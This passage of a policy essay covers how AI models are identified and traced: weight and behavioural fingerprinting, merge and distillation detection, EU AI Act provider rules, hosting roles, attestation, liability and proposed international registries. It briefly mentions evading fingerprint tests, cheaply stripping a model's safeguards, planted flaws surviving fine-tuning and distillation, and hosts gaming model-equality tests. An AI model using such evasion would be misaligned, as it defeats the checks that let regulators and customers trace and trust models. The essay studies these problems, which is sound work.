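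These tests also mostly assume that nobody is trying to evade them. *Stemma* (2026), which needs only text answers from the suspect model, explicitly assumes that the model's operator does not detect or alter responses to the test questions. Someone with the weights can rearrange them so that the model works as before but direct comparisons fail. The modelDNA tool includes one measurement that still works after such a rearrangement, but its developers don't claim it can catch someone willing to retrain the model. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) used 76 derivative models to test a fingerprint based on how models refuse requests. The fingerprint survived fine-tuning and merging but was vulnerable to attacks that break a model's safeguards, and the people who strip safeguards are among those a regulator would most like to trace.

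A match between two models also doesn't show which came first. Either could be the parent, or both could descend from a third. *Witness Overlap* tries to work out the direction of descent from other members of the same family, while Chang and colleagues relied on documentation.

A July 2025 dispute over whether Huawei had copied an Alibaba model shows what can happen without a trusted party to check the evidence. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), published by an anonymous group, measures how widely the weights spread in the attention part of each layer and compares the resulting curves. Bin Adil and Aamir report that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B had a correlation of 0.927 on this measure, against roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied copying, the group's code disappeared from the internet, and no neutral party could rerun the analysis. The method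 is also less reliable for small models, which are more likely to resemble each other by chance. Both companies are Chinese, so a country label would have been the same whether or not Huawei had copied the model.

### Reading a merged model's recipe

Most merging methods mix the parent models' weights using simple arithmetic, which an investigator can often reverse, so a weight fingerprint may still help identify the parents. Suppose a weight is 0.26 in one parent and 0.18 in the other, and the merged model takes 60% from the first and 40% from the second. The merged weight is 0.6 × 0.26 + 0.4 × 0.18 = 0.228. Anyone who knows the three weights can calculate the 60% share.

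Real merges are messier, so modelDNA finds the mixture of parents that best fits about 500,000 sampled weights. The parents are usually fine-tunes of the same base, so they are almost identical, with cosine similarities above 0.99. The tool therefore requires the parents' shares to add up to 100% and compares the models' differences from a common reference point, preferably the shared base. These differences reflect each parent's fine-tuning and are much easier to tell apart.

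Bin Adil and Aamir checked this against merges with published recipes. For Monarch-7B, whose creator mixed three models in proportions of 36%, 34% and 30%, the tool estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. For NeuralPipe-7B, which mixes its two parents differently in each layer, it recovered the pattern almost exactly. Yet the tool did not label Monarch-7B a merge, because the evidence fell below a threshold that keeps ordinary fine-tunes from being wrongly labeled as merges. It also needs a list of candidate parents. When a list included a model's grandparents but not its true parent, the tool assigned 44% of the mixture to one grandparent.

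Other methods also find merged parents fairly well. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared a merged model, EvoLLM-JP-7B, with its three parents, and most of the fingerprints it tested still showed a strong resemblance to all three. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method for finding several relatives at once while limiting false matches. When two of 50 candidates were true relatives, the method's list included both 96% of the time and had 2.1 names on average. These experiments are small, but merging evidently leaves a model's parents detectable.

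### Why distillation is harder to detect

Distillation does not pass on weights, so Bin Adil and Aamir describe it as invisible to every method that compares weights. The remaining option is to compare behaviour, but *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) points out that behavioural tests produce many false positives, because models trained on similar data behave alike even without distillation.

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by comparing the suspect model with an earlier version of itself. The method measures each version's average loss per token on a candidate teacher's answers, where a lower loss means a better prediction. The teacher's score is the earlier version's loss minus the later version's. For example, if the loss fell from 1.4 to 0.9 on teacher X's answers and from 1.2 to 1.0 on teacher Y's, X would score 0.5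 and Y 0.2, making X the likelier teacher by a margin of 0.3.

The method works very well when the true teacher is among the candidates. In the main test, it picked the right teacher out of ten for all seven real models, and it was nearly perfect on 19 students the researchers distilled themselves.

Deciding whether any distillation took place is much harder. The researchers chose a minimum margin that gave the right answer in 85.5% of their controlled cases, but on real models it was right in only 53.6%, little better than chance. Accuracy rose to 92.9% when they reset the margin using other students of the same teacher. When they set it without any examples from that teacher, accuracy in the controlled tests was 60.5%. In 5 of 19 cases where they had removed the true teacher from the list of candidates, the method wrongly identified another model as the teacher.

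The method also needs the teacher's full reasoning. When the researchers used only final answers, it failed to identify the teacher at all. Many closed models show users only a summary of their reasoning, or none, so an outsider could not run the test on them properly. The White House's accusation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable is an example of the difficulty. If Anthropic keeps Fable's full reasoning private, only Anthropic has the evidence needed to test the claim, and it is the alleged victim. (One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which also has an interest in catching distillers.)

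An origin identifier can include a parent model, which an inspector could check, but its record of a teacher model would depend mainly on what the developer chose to declare.

### When does the modifier become responsible?

The EU's AI Act puts most duties for a model on its provider, normally the company that develops it and places it on the market under its own name. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the result, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out a test.

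Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), someone who modifies a model counts as the provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

Suppose that the laboratory in country A used 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its model, and the software company in country B fine-tunes it on insurance claims with 2 × 10²². The fine-tuning uses about 0.7% as much computation as the original training. The threshold is a third of the original computation, or 10²⁴ operations, which is 50 times what the company used. The laboratory therefore remains the model's provider, even though the model now processes insurance claims under the software company's brand.

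The answer may change if the laboratory keeps its figure secret. When a modifier doesn't know the original computation and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold. For a model without systemic risk, this is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²², which is one thirtieth of the threshold in the example. A company that fine-tuned the model with 5 × 10²² operations would be far below the threshold if it knew the laboratory's figure, but above the fixed one if it didn't. It is odd that one company's secrecy can make another company a provider, but this shouldn't happen often because the guidelines explain how to estimate computation.

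For a model with systemic risk, the substitute is a third of 10²⁵. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10²⁵ figure, which dates from 2023, and that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

A modifier that exceeds the threshold must document its own changes and summarise the new training data, but it has no such duties for the original developer's work. If the original model had systemic risk, however, the law presumes that the new one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission. The threshold applies only to modifiers other than the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that any later changes the original developer makes count as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much computation they use.

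A company can also become the provider without training anything. This happens when it builds a model into a product for the EU even though the developer clearly bars others from distributing or using the model there.

The one-third test appears unchanged by this year's amendments to the AI Act. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), dated 30 July, lists the amendments without mentioning any change to the test and treats the guidelines as current. The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the test but notes that the guidelines aren't legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August. It seems to prefer persuasion for now. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies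 obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office expects to rely mainly on technical discussions with companies and to use formal powers when those fail.

Computation is a convenient measure, but it doesn't track danger very well. Removing most of the safeguards from the Zhipu model in the House committees' report would cost an estimated $4,400 and use only a tiny fraction of the original computation. Since the one-third figure is only an indication, the Commission could argue that the change still makes a significant difference to systemic risk. But its own FAQ says companies become providers "specifically" when they pass one-third, so the modifier would have a good counterargument.

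Merging fits the test even less well. Averaging two sets of weights involves no training, so a merge on its own could never reach the threshold, although the result may have abilities that neither parent had. The test also compares the modification with "the original model", and a merged model has at least two. The test does not seem to apply to distillation if the student starts from random weights, because the student's maker has then developed a new model and is its provider, whatever the student learned from the teacher.

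Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must make sure that a model modified below the threshold complies. This implies that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it didn't make. If nobody updates the documents, a customer of the company in B could receive a description of the original model instead of the modified one it is using.

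### Naming duties in licences

Some developers use their licences to keep their names attached to derivative models. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires anyone who distributes a model made from Llama to put "Llama" at the start of its name and to display "Built with Llama" on a related website or in the product. The naming requirement also applies to models trained on Llama's outputs, so the written terms cover distillation as well as fine-tuning.

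Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5 requires less. A company must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5" in its product only if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. A small company can therefore build on Kimi without telling its customers. Anysphere's Composer 2, which is built on Kimi, would have needed the label only if it met one of these conditions and Anysphere had no separate agreement with Moonshot.

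The appendix to the Cisco and VAIL study gives some indirect evidence that naming rules work. All nine of the Llama-based Nemotron models in VAIL's catalogue have names that begin with "Llama", as Llama's licence requires. Of the 27 Nemotron models built on Qwen, only one has "Qwen" in its name. Alibaba releases most Qwen models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such rule. Nvidia made both sets of models, which suggests that it included "Llama" in the names because of the rule and not out of a general habit of openness.

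But NVIDIA is a large company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, and most publishers are less visible and less careful. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a finding that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent, though some of these may have been trained from scratch. When DeepSeek distilled its model into Llama, it put "Llama" in the middle of the new models' names rather than at the start. A licence is also effective only if the developer is willing to enforce it, and Meta has little reason to pursue a hobbyist over a name.

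The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some duties. The European Commission accepts that an open-source licence can require users to credit the original creator, but not that it can require extra permission once a product has a certain number of users. Kimi's clause falls between the two, because it requires credit only once a product reaches a certain size. A rule that every derivative must credit its parent would be easier to reconcile with the Commission's guidelines, and it would record more of the lineage.

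### Three ways to mark a derivative

A register of models could let a derivative keep its parent's mark, give it a new one, or give it a new one with a link to its parents. The differences between these options are clearest for a merged model. Suppose a French company and a Chinese company each fine-tune the same American base model. A start-up in Brazil merges the two fine-tuned models, 60% French and 40% Chinese, and sells the result to customers including an American government contractor.

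If derivatives keep the parent's mark, a merged model needs a rule for choosing between its parents. Choosing the parent with the larger share would make the model French, and the contractor would learn nothing about the model's Chinese parent. The start-up could also change the model's nationality by changing the mix from 60/40 to 40/60. In a model like NeuralPipe-7B, where the mix varies from layer to layer, which parent has the larger share depends on how one counts. The register could show both marks, which would describe the model's ancestry. But if a mark is supposed to identify who is responsible for the model, regulators would write to two companies that had never heard of the start-up and could not correct its product.

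A new mark fixes this problem. The model would be Brazilian, and a regulator would know to contact the start-up. Aircraft marks work roughly this way. But the new mark would not show the model's French and Chinese parents. Anyone who wanted to hide a model's origin could merge it with another, which takes little computation, and register the result under a new mark. An aircraft's permanent serial number guards against this.

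The third option is to issue a new mark and record the parents alongside it. The entry would name the start-up as the company now responsible for the model and list the two parents with their shares. Each parent's entry would lead back to the American base. The contractor could see the Chinese company's contribution and decide whether its rules allowed the model. If someone later found a hidden flaw in the Chinese parent, they could also use the register to find every model that might have inherited it. This is a realistic concern. Chang and colleagues cite research in which deliberately planted flaws survived fine-tuning and, in some cases, passed from teacher to student through distillation.

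Lineage records depend on developers' honesty, but fingerprints could help check them. Merge analysis works only with a good list of candidate parents, and a register that stored a fingerprint of every entry would provide one. If the start-up left out the Chinese parent, an inspector could test the merged model against all registered fine-tunes of the same base and would probably find the missing parent. This wouldn't work for an unregistered parent or for a teacher model. The entry should therefore distinguish between ancestors that an inspector has checked and those that the developer has only declared.

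Paperwork is a concern, because Hugging Face had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026 and most of their owners aren't going to fill in forms for a regulator. But a lineage entry can be very short, since each developer needs to name only the models it used directly. Governments could require an entry from anyone who sells a derivative model, and impose heavier duties, such as safety testing, only when the changes meet a threshold like the EU's. Sellers would then have to record even light changes, which would also close the gap that Orrick identified.

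NVIDIA's AceReason-Nemotron-7B shows how much a lineage entry could add. NVIDIA made it by further training a DeepSeek model, which was itself a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its own R1. An entry would list one American company and two Chinese ones, with R1 as a teacher, whereas neither Chinese company appears in the model's name. A contractor who saw only the name would have no reason to check whether the model counts as a "successor" under the American defence ban on DeepSeek, which is debatable.

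## Who answers for a model run from a cloud in another country?

A hosted model can reach the public through four organisations. The developer trains the model, and the host runs it on its computers. An integrator adapts it to a particular job, such as by fine-tuning it, writing its standing instructions and connecting it to customer records. The deployer offers the result under its own name. One company may fill more than one of these roles. The host and the deployer can usually stop a harmful service within minutes, but a country-of-origin label identifies only the developer.

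### From a guest's question to an answer

Airbnb's use of Alibaba's Qwen is a well-documented example. The usage figures in news stories come from the House committees' November report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, which relied on documents, briefings and written answers from the companies. According to Bot Mutiny, the report describes an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and a fine-tuned model that summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

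The first figure does not show how many answers Qwen wrote. Fortune (2025) reported that Airbnb had built its customer service agent on 13 models, including some from OpenAI, Alibaba and Google. One conversation might therefore involve models from two countries. The mix of models may also explain how Airbnb can say that most of its AI activity runs on American models.

In a typical system of this kind, a guest's message goes first to the deployer's software, which adds instructions and booking details. The software sends everything to the host, whose computers run it through the weights and return text. The software then shows the guest this text or acts on it, for example by offering a button that changes the reservation.

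| Party | In the Airbnb case | Can it see the messages? | Can it change the model? | Can it switch the model off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Alibaba | No, unless somebody sends them | Only in versions it has yet to release | No |
| Host | US-based providers | Usually, while processing them | Yes, by loading different files | Yes, on its own machines |
| Integrator | Apparently Airbnb | Yes | Yes, by retraining it or changing its instructions | Yes, by disconnecting it |
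| Deployer | Airbnb | Yes | Yes, by choosing another model | Yes, for its own customers |
| User | Guest or host of a property | Only their own | No | No, but they can stop using it |

Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, told Bloomberg News that American lawmakers had misunderstood the technology. Lung quotes him as saying, "An open-source model does not have access to data." He is right that weights on an American server don't send anything to Alibaba by themselves. But the model processes whatever the software gives it, which the host can normally read too. A model that can browse the internet or send emails needs further controls, because it could pass data through those tools.

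Airbnb's phrase "US-based service providers" describes where the companies are based, not necessarily where their servers are, since an American cloud company may have data centres in Ireland or Singapore. According to IANS, Airbnb told investigators that the servers are also in the United States. For a guest in France, the model's cloud host and its developer are then both abroad.

### What a "China-origin" mark would tell the guest

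If the chat window carried a mark saying "China-origin model", the guest would learn that a Chinese company had trained the base model. That matters because the model could have hidden flaws or give slanted answers. Representative Moolenaar told Reuters, which AsiaOne cites, that risks remain even if American companies run Chinese models on their own infrastructure.

The guest would probably also wrongly conclude that the conversation was going to China. If Airbnb instead sent the messages to a Qwen service on Alibaba's own cloud, Alibaba could read them, suddenly change the model or cut Airbnb off. The mark would be the same in both cases, though the second is far riskier for the guest's privacy.

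The mark also wouldn't show Airbnb's changes to the model or which of several models wrote a particular answer. To complain about a bad answer, the guest needs Airbnb's name, which is already on the screen. An investigator would need the name of the company hosting the model and a record of which model version wrote the answer.

### The four roles in the American procurement clause

GSA, the federal purchasing agency, had to divide responsibility along this chain when it drafted its contract clause on language models. The March draft made the contractor answerable for any company that provided, operated or licensed the AI system, even if that company was not a subcontractor, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The June draft replaced this rule with four defined roles. The table gives Crowell & Moring's account of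 the definitions, along with the nearest equivalents in aviation.

| Role in the June draft | What the company does | Nearest equivalent in aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Designs, trains or makes available the underlying model | The aircraft's designer, under the State of Design |
| System operator | Hosts and runs the model | The airline that flies the aircraft |
| System integrator | Selects, configures and adapts the model for a particular use | A firm that converts an airliner to carry cargo |
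| Service provider | Delivers the finished product to customers | The airline that sells the ticket |

One airline often both sells the ticket and flies the aircraft, so aviation law can put most duties on a single operator. Hosted AI is more like a code-share flight, because the company the customer deals with may not run the model. Aviation also controls its equivalent of the integrator much more tightly, since an aviation authority has to approve a cargo conversion before the aircraft flies again. All four roles belong to companies, so none corresponds to the State of Registry, and the duties would have reached each company through a chain of contracts.

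PSC, a trade association for government contractors, told GSA that the requirement to pass duties on to developers was unworkable for open-weight models (PSC, 2026). Anyone can download Alibaba's Qwen under its published licence without negotiating with the company, so a contractor has no practical way to make Alibaba accept new duties.

GSA then dropped the four roles. The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a "class deviation", which works as policy while GSA prepares a formal rule. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors now have to pass duties on only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this over the summer, saying that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* adds that the duties pass to these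 subcontractors only if they also design, develop, deploy, or operate and monitor AI.

If a contractor offered the government a Qwen model on an American cloud, the cloud company would have duties under the clause and Alibaba would probably have none. This makes sense for privacy, since Alibaba would never receive the data, but it does less about a flaw that was in the weights before anyone downloaded them. GSA seems to have recognised this, because it excuses contractors from passing on the foreign-control requirements for fully open models but not for models with only their weights published. The contractor must therefore still deal with Qwen's origin, even though Alibaba has signed nothing.

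The clause also gives the government some control over a model it cannot inspect. According to Will, a contractor has seven days to report a material change that weakens safeguards, increases bias or worsens performance, and the government can suspend use at any time. A guest on Airbnb has no comparable right to be told when the model changes.

### Could one government pass oversight to another?

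Article 83 bis of the Chicago Convention lets the state where an aircraft is registered transfer oversight of it to the operator's state. An AI version would let the developer's state transfer oversight of a model to the host's state. But the developer's state may have no responsibility to transfer, since no treaty makes China, for example, answerable for a copy of Qwen running in Virginia.

The host's state also doesn't need permission to act. Portugal can't take over responsibility for the airworthiness of an Irish-registered aircraft without Ireland's agreement, but the United States can already regulate computers on its own territory. Its inspectors lack information more than authority, because they may not know how the developer trained the model, which faults it has found since, or whether other hosts have reported the same problem. A useful agreement would oblige the developer's state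 to pass on safety documents and warnings, much as a State of Design tells registries about faults in an aircraft type.

Such an agreement would be most practical for closed models. Suppose a French developer licenses a closed model to one cloud company in Canada. France would know who the host is, and the two governments could agree that Canada checks security and the deployed version while France examines training and testing. If the developer had published the weights instead, hundreds of Canadian companies might be running them without telling anyone. Governments have struggled to finish aircraft agreements before short leases expire, and they could have even less time with AI models because a company can move one to a new host in an afternoon.

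### Testing which model a service runs

Even with a perfect register of weights, the customer of a remote service would not know which weights had produced an answer. Hosts have a motive to substitute a smaller or more heavily quantised model, because it costs less to run. Asking the model its name helps little, since the host can instruct it to give any name.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used statistical tests to check whether a service was running the model it claimed to offer. They sent the same prompts repeatedly to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then measured whether the two sets of answers differed by more than chance would explain. With an average of only ten samples per prompt, their best test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across altered models, including quantised, watermarked and fine-tuned ones. In the summer of 2024 they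 tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that did not match those from the weights Meta had released.

Customers who thought they were buying the same model were getting noticeably different ones. The 11 hosts weren't necessarily cheating, since some may have quantised the model openly or had a bug in their software.

*LLMmap* (2024) identifies a model from its replies to carefully chosen questions. With eight questions, it picked the right one of 42 known versions more than 95% of the time, but a classifier like this is less useful for a private fine-tune it has never seen. *DiFR* (2025) requires more cooperation because the auditor needs a trusted copy of the weights and the random seed that the host used. The auditor regenerates the answer and measures how much the host's version differs from it. After about 300 tokens, this separated a 4-bit model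 from the original almost perfectly.

A dishonest host can make detection harder by substituting a cheaper model for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined this tactic and found that tests based on text alone worked poorly against subtle or adaptive cheating. If a host diverts one request in ten, the average difference shrinks to a tenth, and a test like Gao's needs roughly a hundred times as many samples. The host could also recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model.

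The larger problem for Airbnb's guests is that outsiders have no trusted copy of the customised model. A test against Alibaba's published Qwen would find a difference, but couldn't show whether Airbnb had fine-tuned the model or a cloud host had replaced it. Airbnb could test its cloud hosts if it kept a copy of the weights, so these methods protect a deployer from its host much better than they protect the public from the deployer or the host.

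### Chips that sign for their software

Hardware attestation tries to replace these statistical tests with a signed statement from the machine itself. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, supports it together with suitable processors from Intel or AMD. A full check of a hosted model would work roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
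2. When the machine starts, protected hardware hashes the software it loads. That software hashes the model's weights before running them.
3. The customer sends a random number. The machine returns a signed report containing the number, the hashes and an encryption key. The random number stops the host from reusing an old report.
4. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones. It then encrypts the question so that only the protected machine can read it.

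This could let the customer learn which weights are running and prevent the host from reading the messages. Apple built a related system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. An iPhone sends a request only to servers that can prove they are running software Apple has published for inspection.

Attestation needs something like the hash register to be useful to a regulator. An attestation report might prove that a machine has loaded a file with a certain hash, but somebody still has to vouch that the file is Airbnb's customised Qwen. The report also doesn't normally show where the machine is, so an official who cared about the host's country would need other evidence.

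The host's physical control of the machine is a more serious weakness. In October 2025, *TEE.fail* showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract its secret keys by attaching a device to the memory, using equipment that cost under $1,000, and then forge attestations, including ones for Nvidia's protected mode. A large cloud company is unlikely to risk its reputation by trying this, but the hosts a customer would most want to check are obscure ones abroad.

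### One harmful answer and three defendants

In a hypothetical case, a travel company in Madrid uses a support assistant built on an open-weight model from a Chinese developer. The company fine-tuned the model and runs it on an American host's servers. A guest in Lyon writes that the carbon monoxide alarm in her flat keeps sounding. The assistant tells her that the battery is probably low and that she should take it out. She does, and spends a week in hospital.

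The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, including software that customers use through a cloud. The guest would have to prove her injury, a defect in the product and a causal link between them, but not that the company was careless. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if she shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

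The travel company is the easiest target because it adapted the model and put its name on the assistant. Its best defence may be a 2021 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. An Austrian newspaper, *Krone*, had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The guest would answer that her complaint is about faulty software, not a printed article. That seems the better view, but courts have yet to settle the question for chatbots.

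To succeed against the developer, she would have to show that a defect in the base model made the assistant defective. If the base model gives sensible advice about alarms, the fault probably came from the fine-tuning or the instructions. The developer may also argue that it supplied free, open-source software outside any commercial activity, which the directive excludes. That argument is weaker for a company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services. Even if she wins, she may struggle to collect damages in China.

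The host is the hardest to sue if it only rented out computers and ran the files it received. The claimant would need evidence that the host contributed to the harm, for example by loading the wrong version of the model or a badly quantised one. A negligence claim would fall under national law, since the European Commission has withdrawn its proposal for an AI liability directive.

In the United States, state law would govern most of the case. To win a negligence claim, the guest would have to prove that each defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it and caused her injury. In some states, a product liability claim could succeed without proof of carelessness, but courts are still deciding when AI counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims over a chatbot proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, including a claim against Google as the alleged supplier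 of a component. The ruling came before the family suing had to prove a defect.

Under the usual American rule for component suppliers, a developer that had no part in building the assistant is generally liable only if the model itself was defective and caused the harm. In California, since January 2026, companies that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. American claimants also have broad powers to demand documents before trial, though the company's terms of service may require customers to use private arbitration instead.

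An identifier would supply only some of the facts that the guest needs:

| Fact | Most useful against | Would an identifier supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Who offered the assistant | Deployer | Yes, but the name is already on the app |
| Who trained the base model | Developer | Yes |
| Who was running the model that day | Host | Only if the record also lists hosts and dates |
| Which version wrote the answer | All three | Only if the deployer logs a version number with each answer |
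| Whether the base model has the same fault | Developer or deployer | No, but it tells an expert which model to test |
| What the fine-tuning and instructions changed | Deployer | No, this needs the deployer's own files |
| Whether the answer caused the injury | All three | No, this needs the messages and medical evidence |

Open weights give the guest one advantage, because her expert can download the base model and ask it about the alarm a few hundred times without the developer's permission. If it nearly always answers that she should leave the flat, she has good evidence against the travel company and should probably drop the developer from the case.

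Some victims don't need to know anything about the model. If an insurer's model wrongly rejects a valid claim, the customer loses money but suffers no injury or property damage from the software, so the EU directive doesn't help her. She can sue the insurer under her policy instead. She has to prove that the policy covers her loss, and it makes no difference whether the mistake came from a clerk, a Chinese model or an American one.

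## What would an international scheme need, and would states join it?

Nobody seems to have designed a complete international scheme for identifying AI models. Several published proposals could supply parts of one, but each lacks something that another provides.

### National registers

The simplest part is a register in each country. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that governments require developers to register any generative model near or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. The developer would tell the government in confidence about the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would keep the weights. It would be illegal to deploy an unregistered model or to use one as a customer.

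The ban on use matters most for foreign models. A government can't easily fine a developer with no office in the country, but it can fine a bank that uses the developer's model. The secrecy is a drawback because a customer or a foreign regulator would learn little beyond the fact that an entry existed.

McKernon and colleagues, who included Hadfield, later proposed adding a searchable public list of registered models, each with a unique identifier. Developers could display a certificate or logo that works like the padlock in a web browser. Business customers would have to check the list, and large companies that didn't would pay fines in proportion to their turnover. The plan relies on business customers because prosecuting everyone who chats with an unregistered model would waste public money.

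A model would need an entry before public release if it passed any of several thresholds, such as 10²⁶ training operations or 10¹⁴ tokens of training data. To limit paperwork, a developer could group similar models into a family. A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the family's highest figure for size, computation or data by about 20%, or if a few years had passed; otherwise the developer would submit only its name.

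That rule makes sense for tracking capability, but a "family" here means one developer's own products. The proposal's summary of what an entry should contain doesn't include parent models, so Anysphere could have registered Composer 2 without naming Kimi. McKernon and colleagues also suggest that countries could recognise each other's entries. A country would first want a way to judge the quality of another country's register.

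### Certifying states instead of firms

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a body to make that judgement, an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies or models. To qualify, a state would have to adopt common standards and show that it could enforce them. In one version, it would license the training and release of models above a threshold such as 10²⁴ operations, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips.

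Trade restrictions would put pressure on states to join. Certified states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states advanced chips. The design draws on ICAO, the IMO and the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. Trager and colleagues cite research finding that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims.

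They also suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement normally takes effort, so each government is tempted to leave it to the others. If every member had already written the trade limits into its own law, the punishment would happen by default and governments would have to act together to stop it. This would make the initial negotiation harder, and if one large market left, others might follow.

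The import rule would require any AI used to develop a product to have been trained in a certified state. Place of training is a poor guide to a model's nationality, but using it is more defensible here because the state with the data centre can inspect the training. However, it is hard to tell which models a product depends on. If a Brazilian factory designs a pump with a fine-tuned version of somebody else's model, a customs officer can't identify either model by inspecting the pump. The proposal therefore needs a record of each model's lineage, which certification doesn't provide.

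Trager and colleagues also recommend exploring a register of who owns specialised AI chips, with a unique ID for each chip. This may be the part of the plan most similar to an aircraft register, since a chip, like an aircraft, is a single object in one place.

### Codes and transponders

*AI Identification* comes closest to proposing a mark that a person could read. It would give a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o a code like US-0000000A-GPT-4O-20250613-3F7X-K9. The parts are the country, the owner, the model family and version, the registration date, four characters from the model's hash, and two characters that catch typing errors. The register would also show whether the model had passed its tests, failed them or been retired, and regulated industries could use only models that had passed.

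The country code stands for the developer's "country of origin or primary jurisdiction", which may be two different places. The full code also doesn't identify parent models, so the code for an American company's fine-tune of Qwen could begin with US and not show that Alibaba developed the original model.

Small changes to a model would not require a new entry. At set checkpoints, the owner would compare the current files with the registered ones, using a score from 0 to 1 based on how many strings of bytes they share. If the difference exceeded a limit set by the regulator, the owner would have to register again. *AI Identification* compares this to a driving licence, which stays valid as the driver's face slowly ages. But the score also changes with quantisation and file format, as the paper acknowledges, so a 4-bit copy of a registered model could be mistaken for a different model. The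 scheme doesn't depend on any particular measure, so a regulator could use a weight fingerprint instead.

A more ambitious part of the proposal would have a running model prove that it is the registered one without revealing its weights. It relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement while keeping the underlying data secret. By the paper's figures, current tools handle at most 10 to 50 million weights, while large models have billions. The paper therefore proposes proving possession of the weights behind the registered hash without computing the full hash inside the proof. This seems doubtful, because anyone can copy a hash, and proving possession of the weights behind it appears to require the same calculation that is too large for current tools.

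Jasper's transponder is meant to show which model is running today, which registers do not. Each model would send live messages reporting its usage and explaining its decisions, and a regulator could receive them directly. Jasper likens this to the oversight of stock exchange trades. It could work for a closed model, but the identifier sits in the code around the model, so anyone who runs published weights could leave it out. Radar can still detect an aircraft with its transponder off, but no equivalent exists for a model that sends no messages. The messages could also give a regulator a running record of people's loan applications and medical questions. A monthly report from each host listing the models it serves would be less intrusive and probably more useful.

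### A specimen identifier

A workable identifier could combine a short public mark with a register entry that records the model's lineage. The specimen below is for the model that the software company in country B made by fine-tuning a country A laboratory's published weights on insurance claims. The company's name and all the numbers are invented.

| Field | Specimen entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
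| Mark | B-5107 | Short enough to print on a letter or show in an app |
| Registering state | B | The state that accepted the entry and must answer questions about it |
| Responsible organisation | Example Claims Ltd, with an address in B | The company that must investigate and correct faults |
| Model and version | Claims Reader 2.1, with a hash of its files | Ties the entry to one exact release |
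| Parent models | A-0312, version 4 (checked by an inspector); no teacher models declared | Shows lineage, and how far to trust the record |
| Date and status | 3 May 2027, in use | Shows whether the company or regulator has since withdrawn this version |
| Link | Address of the entry on B's register | Leads to the current record, not an old copy |

The registering state is one where the responsible organisation has a legal presence, so that the state's regulator has authority over it, even if the model was made elsewhere. This requirement is stricter than the Chicago Convention, which lets each state set its own conditions for registering aircraft.

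Somebody must also decide when a changed model needs a new identifier. *AICID* (2026), a proposal for identifying AI systems that write scientific papers, leaves this to the operator, so one operator might take a new identifier with every new frontier model while another keeps the old one. That may be fine for crediting authors, but an investigator needs to know exactly which files produced an answer. In the specimen, each release therefore gets its own version and hash under the same mark, and a new mark is needed only when a different organisation takes responsibility. The 20% rule could determine when a new version also needs fresh safety information. AICID's requirement that a person with a verified identity authorise each registration is also worth copying.

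### The mark in four countries

Four organisations would have to act before the customer in country D could see B-5107 at the bottom of the insurer's letter rejecting their valid claim.

1. **Country A.** The laboratory registers its model as A-0312 before publishing the weights, and A's regulator confirms that the laboratory exists. If A has not joined the scheme, the company in B has to list the parent as unregistered and give its hash.
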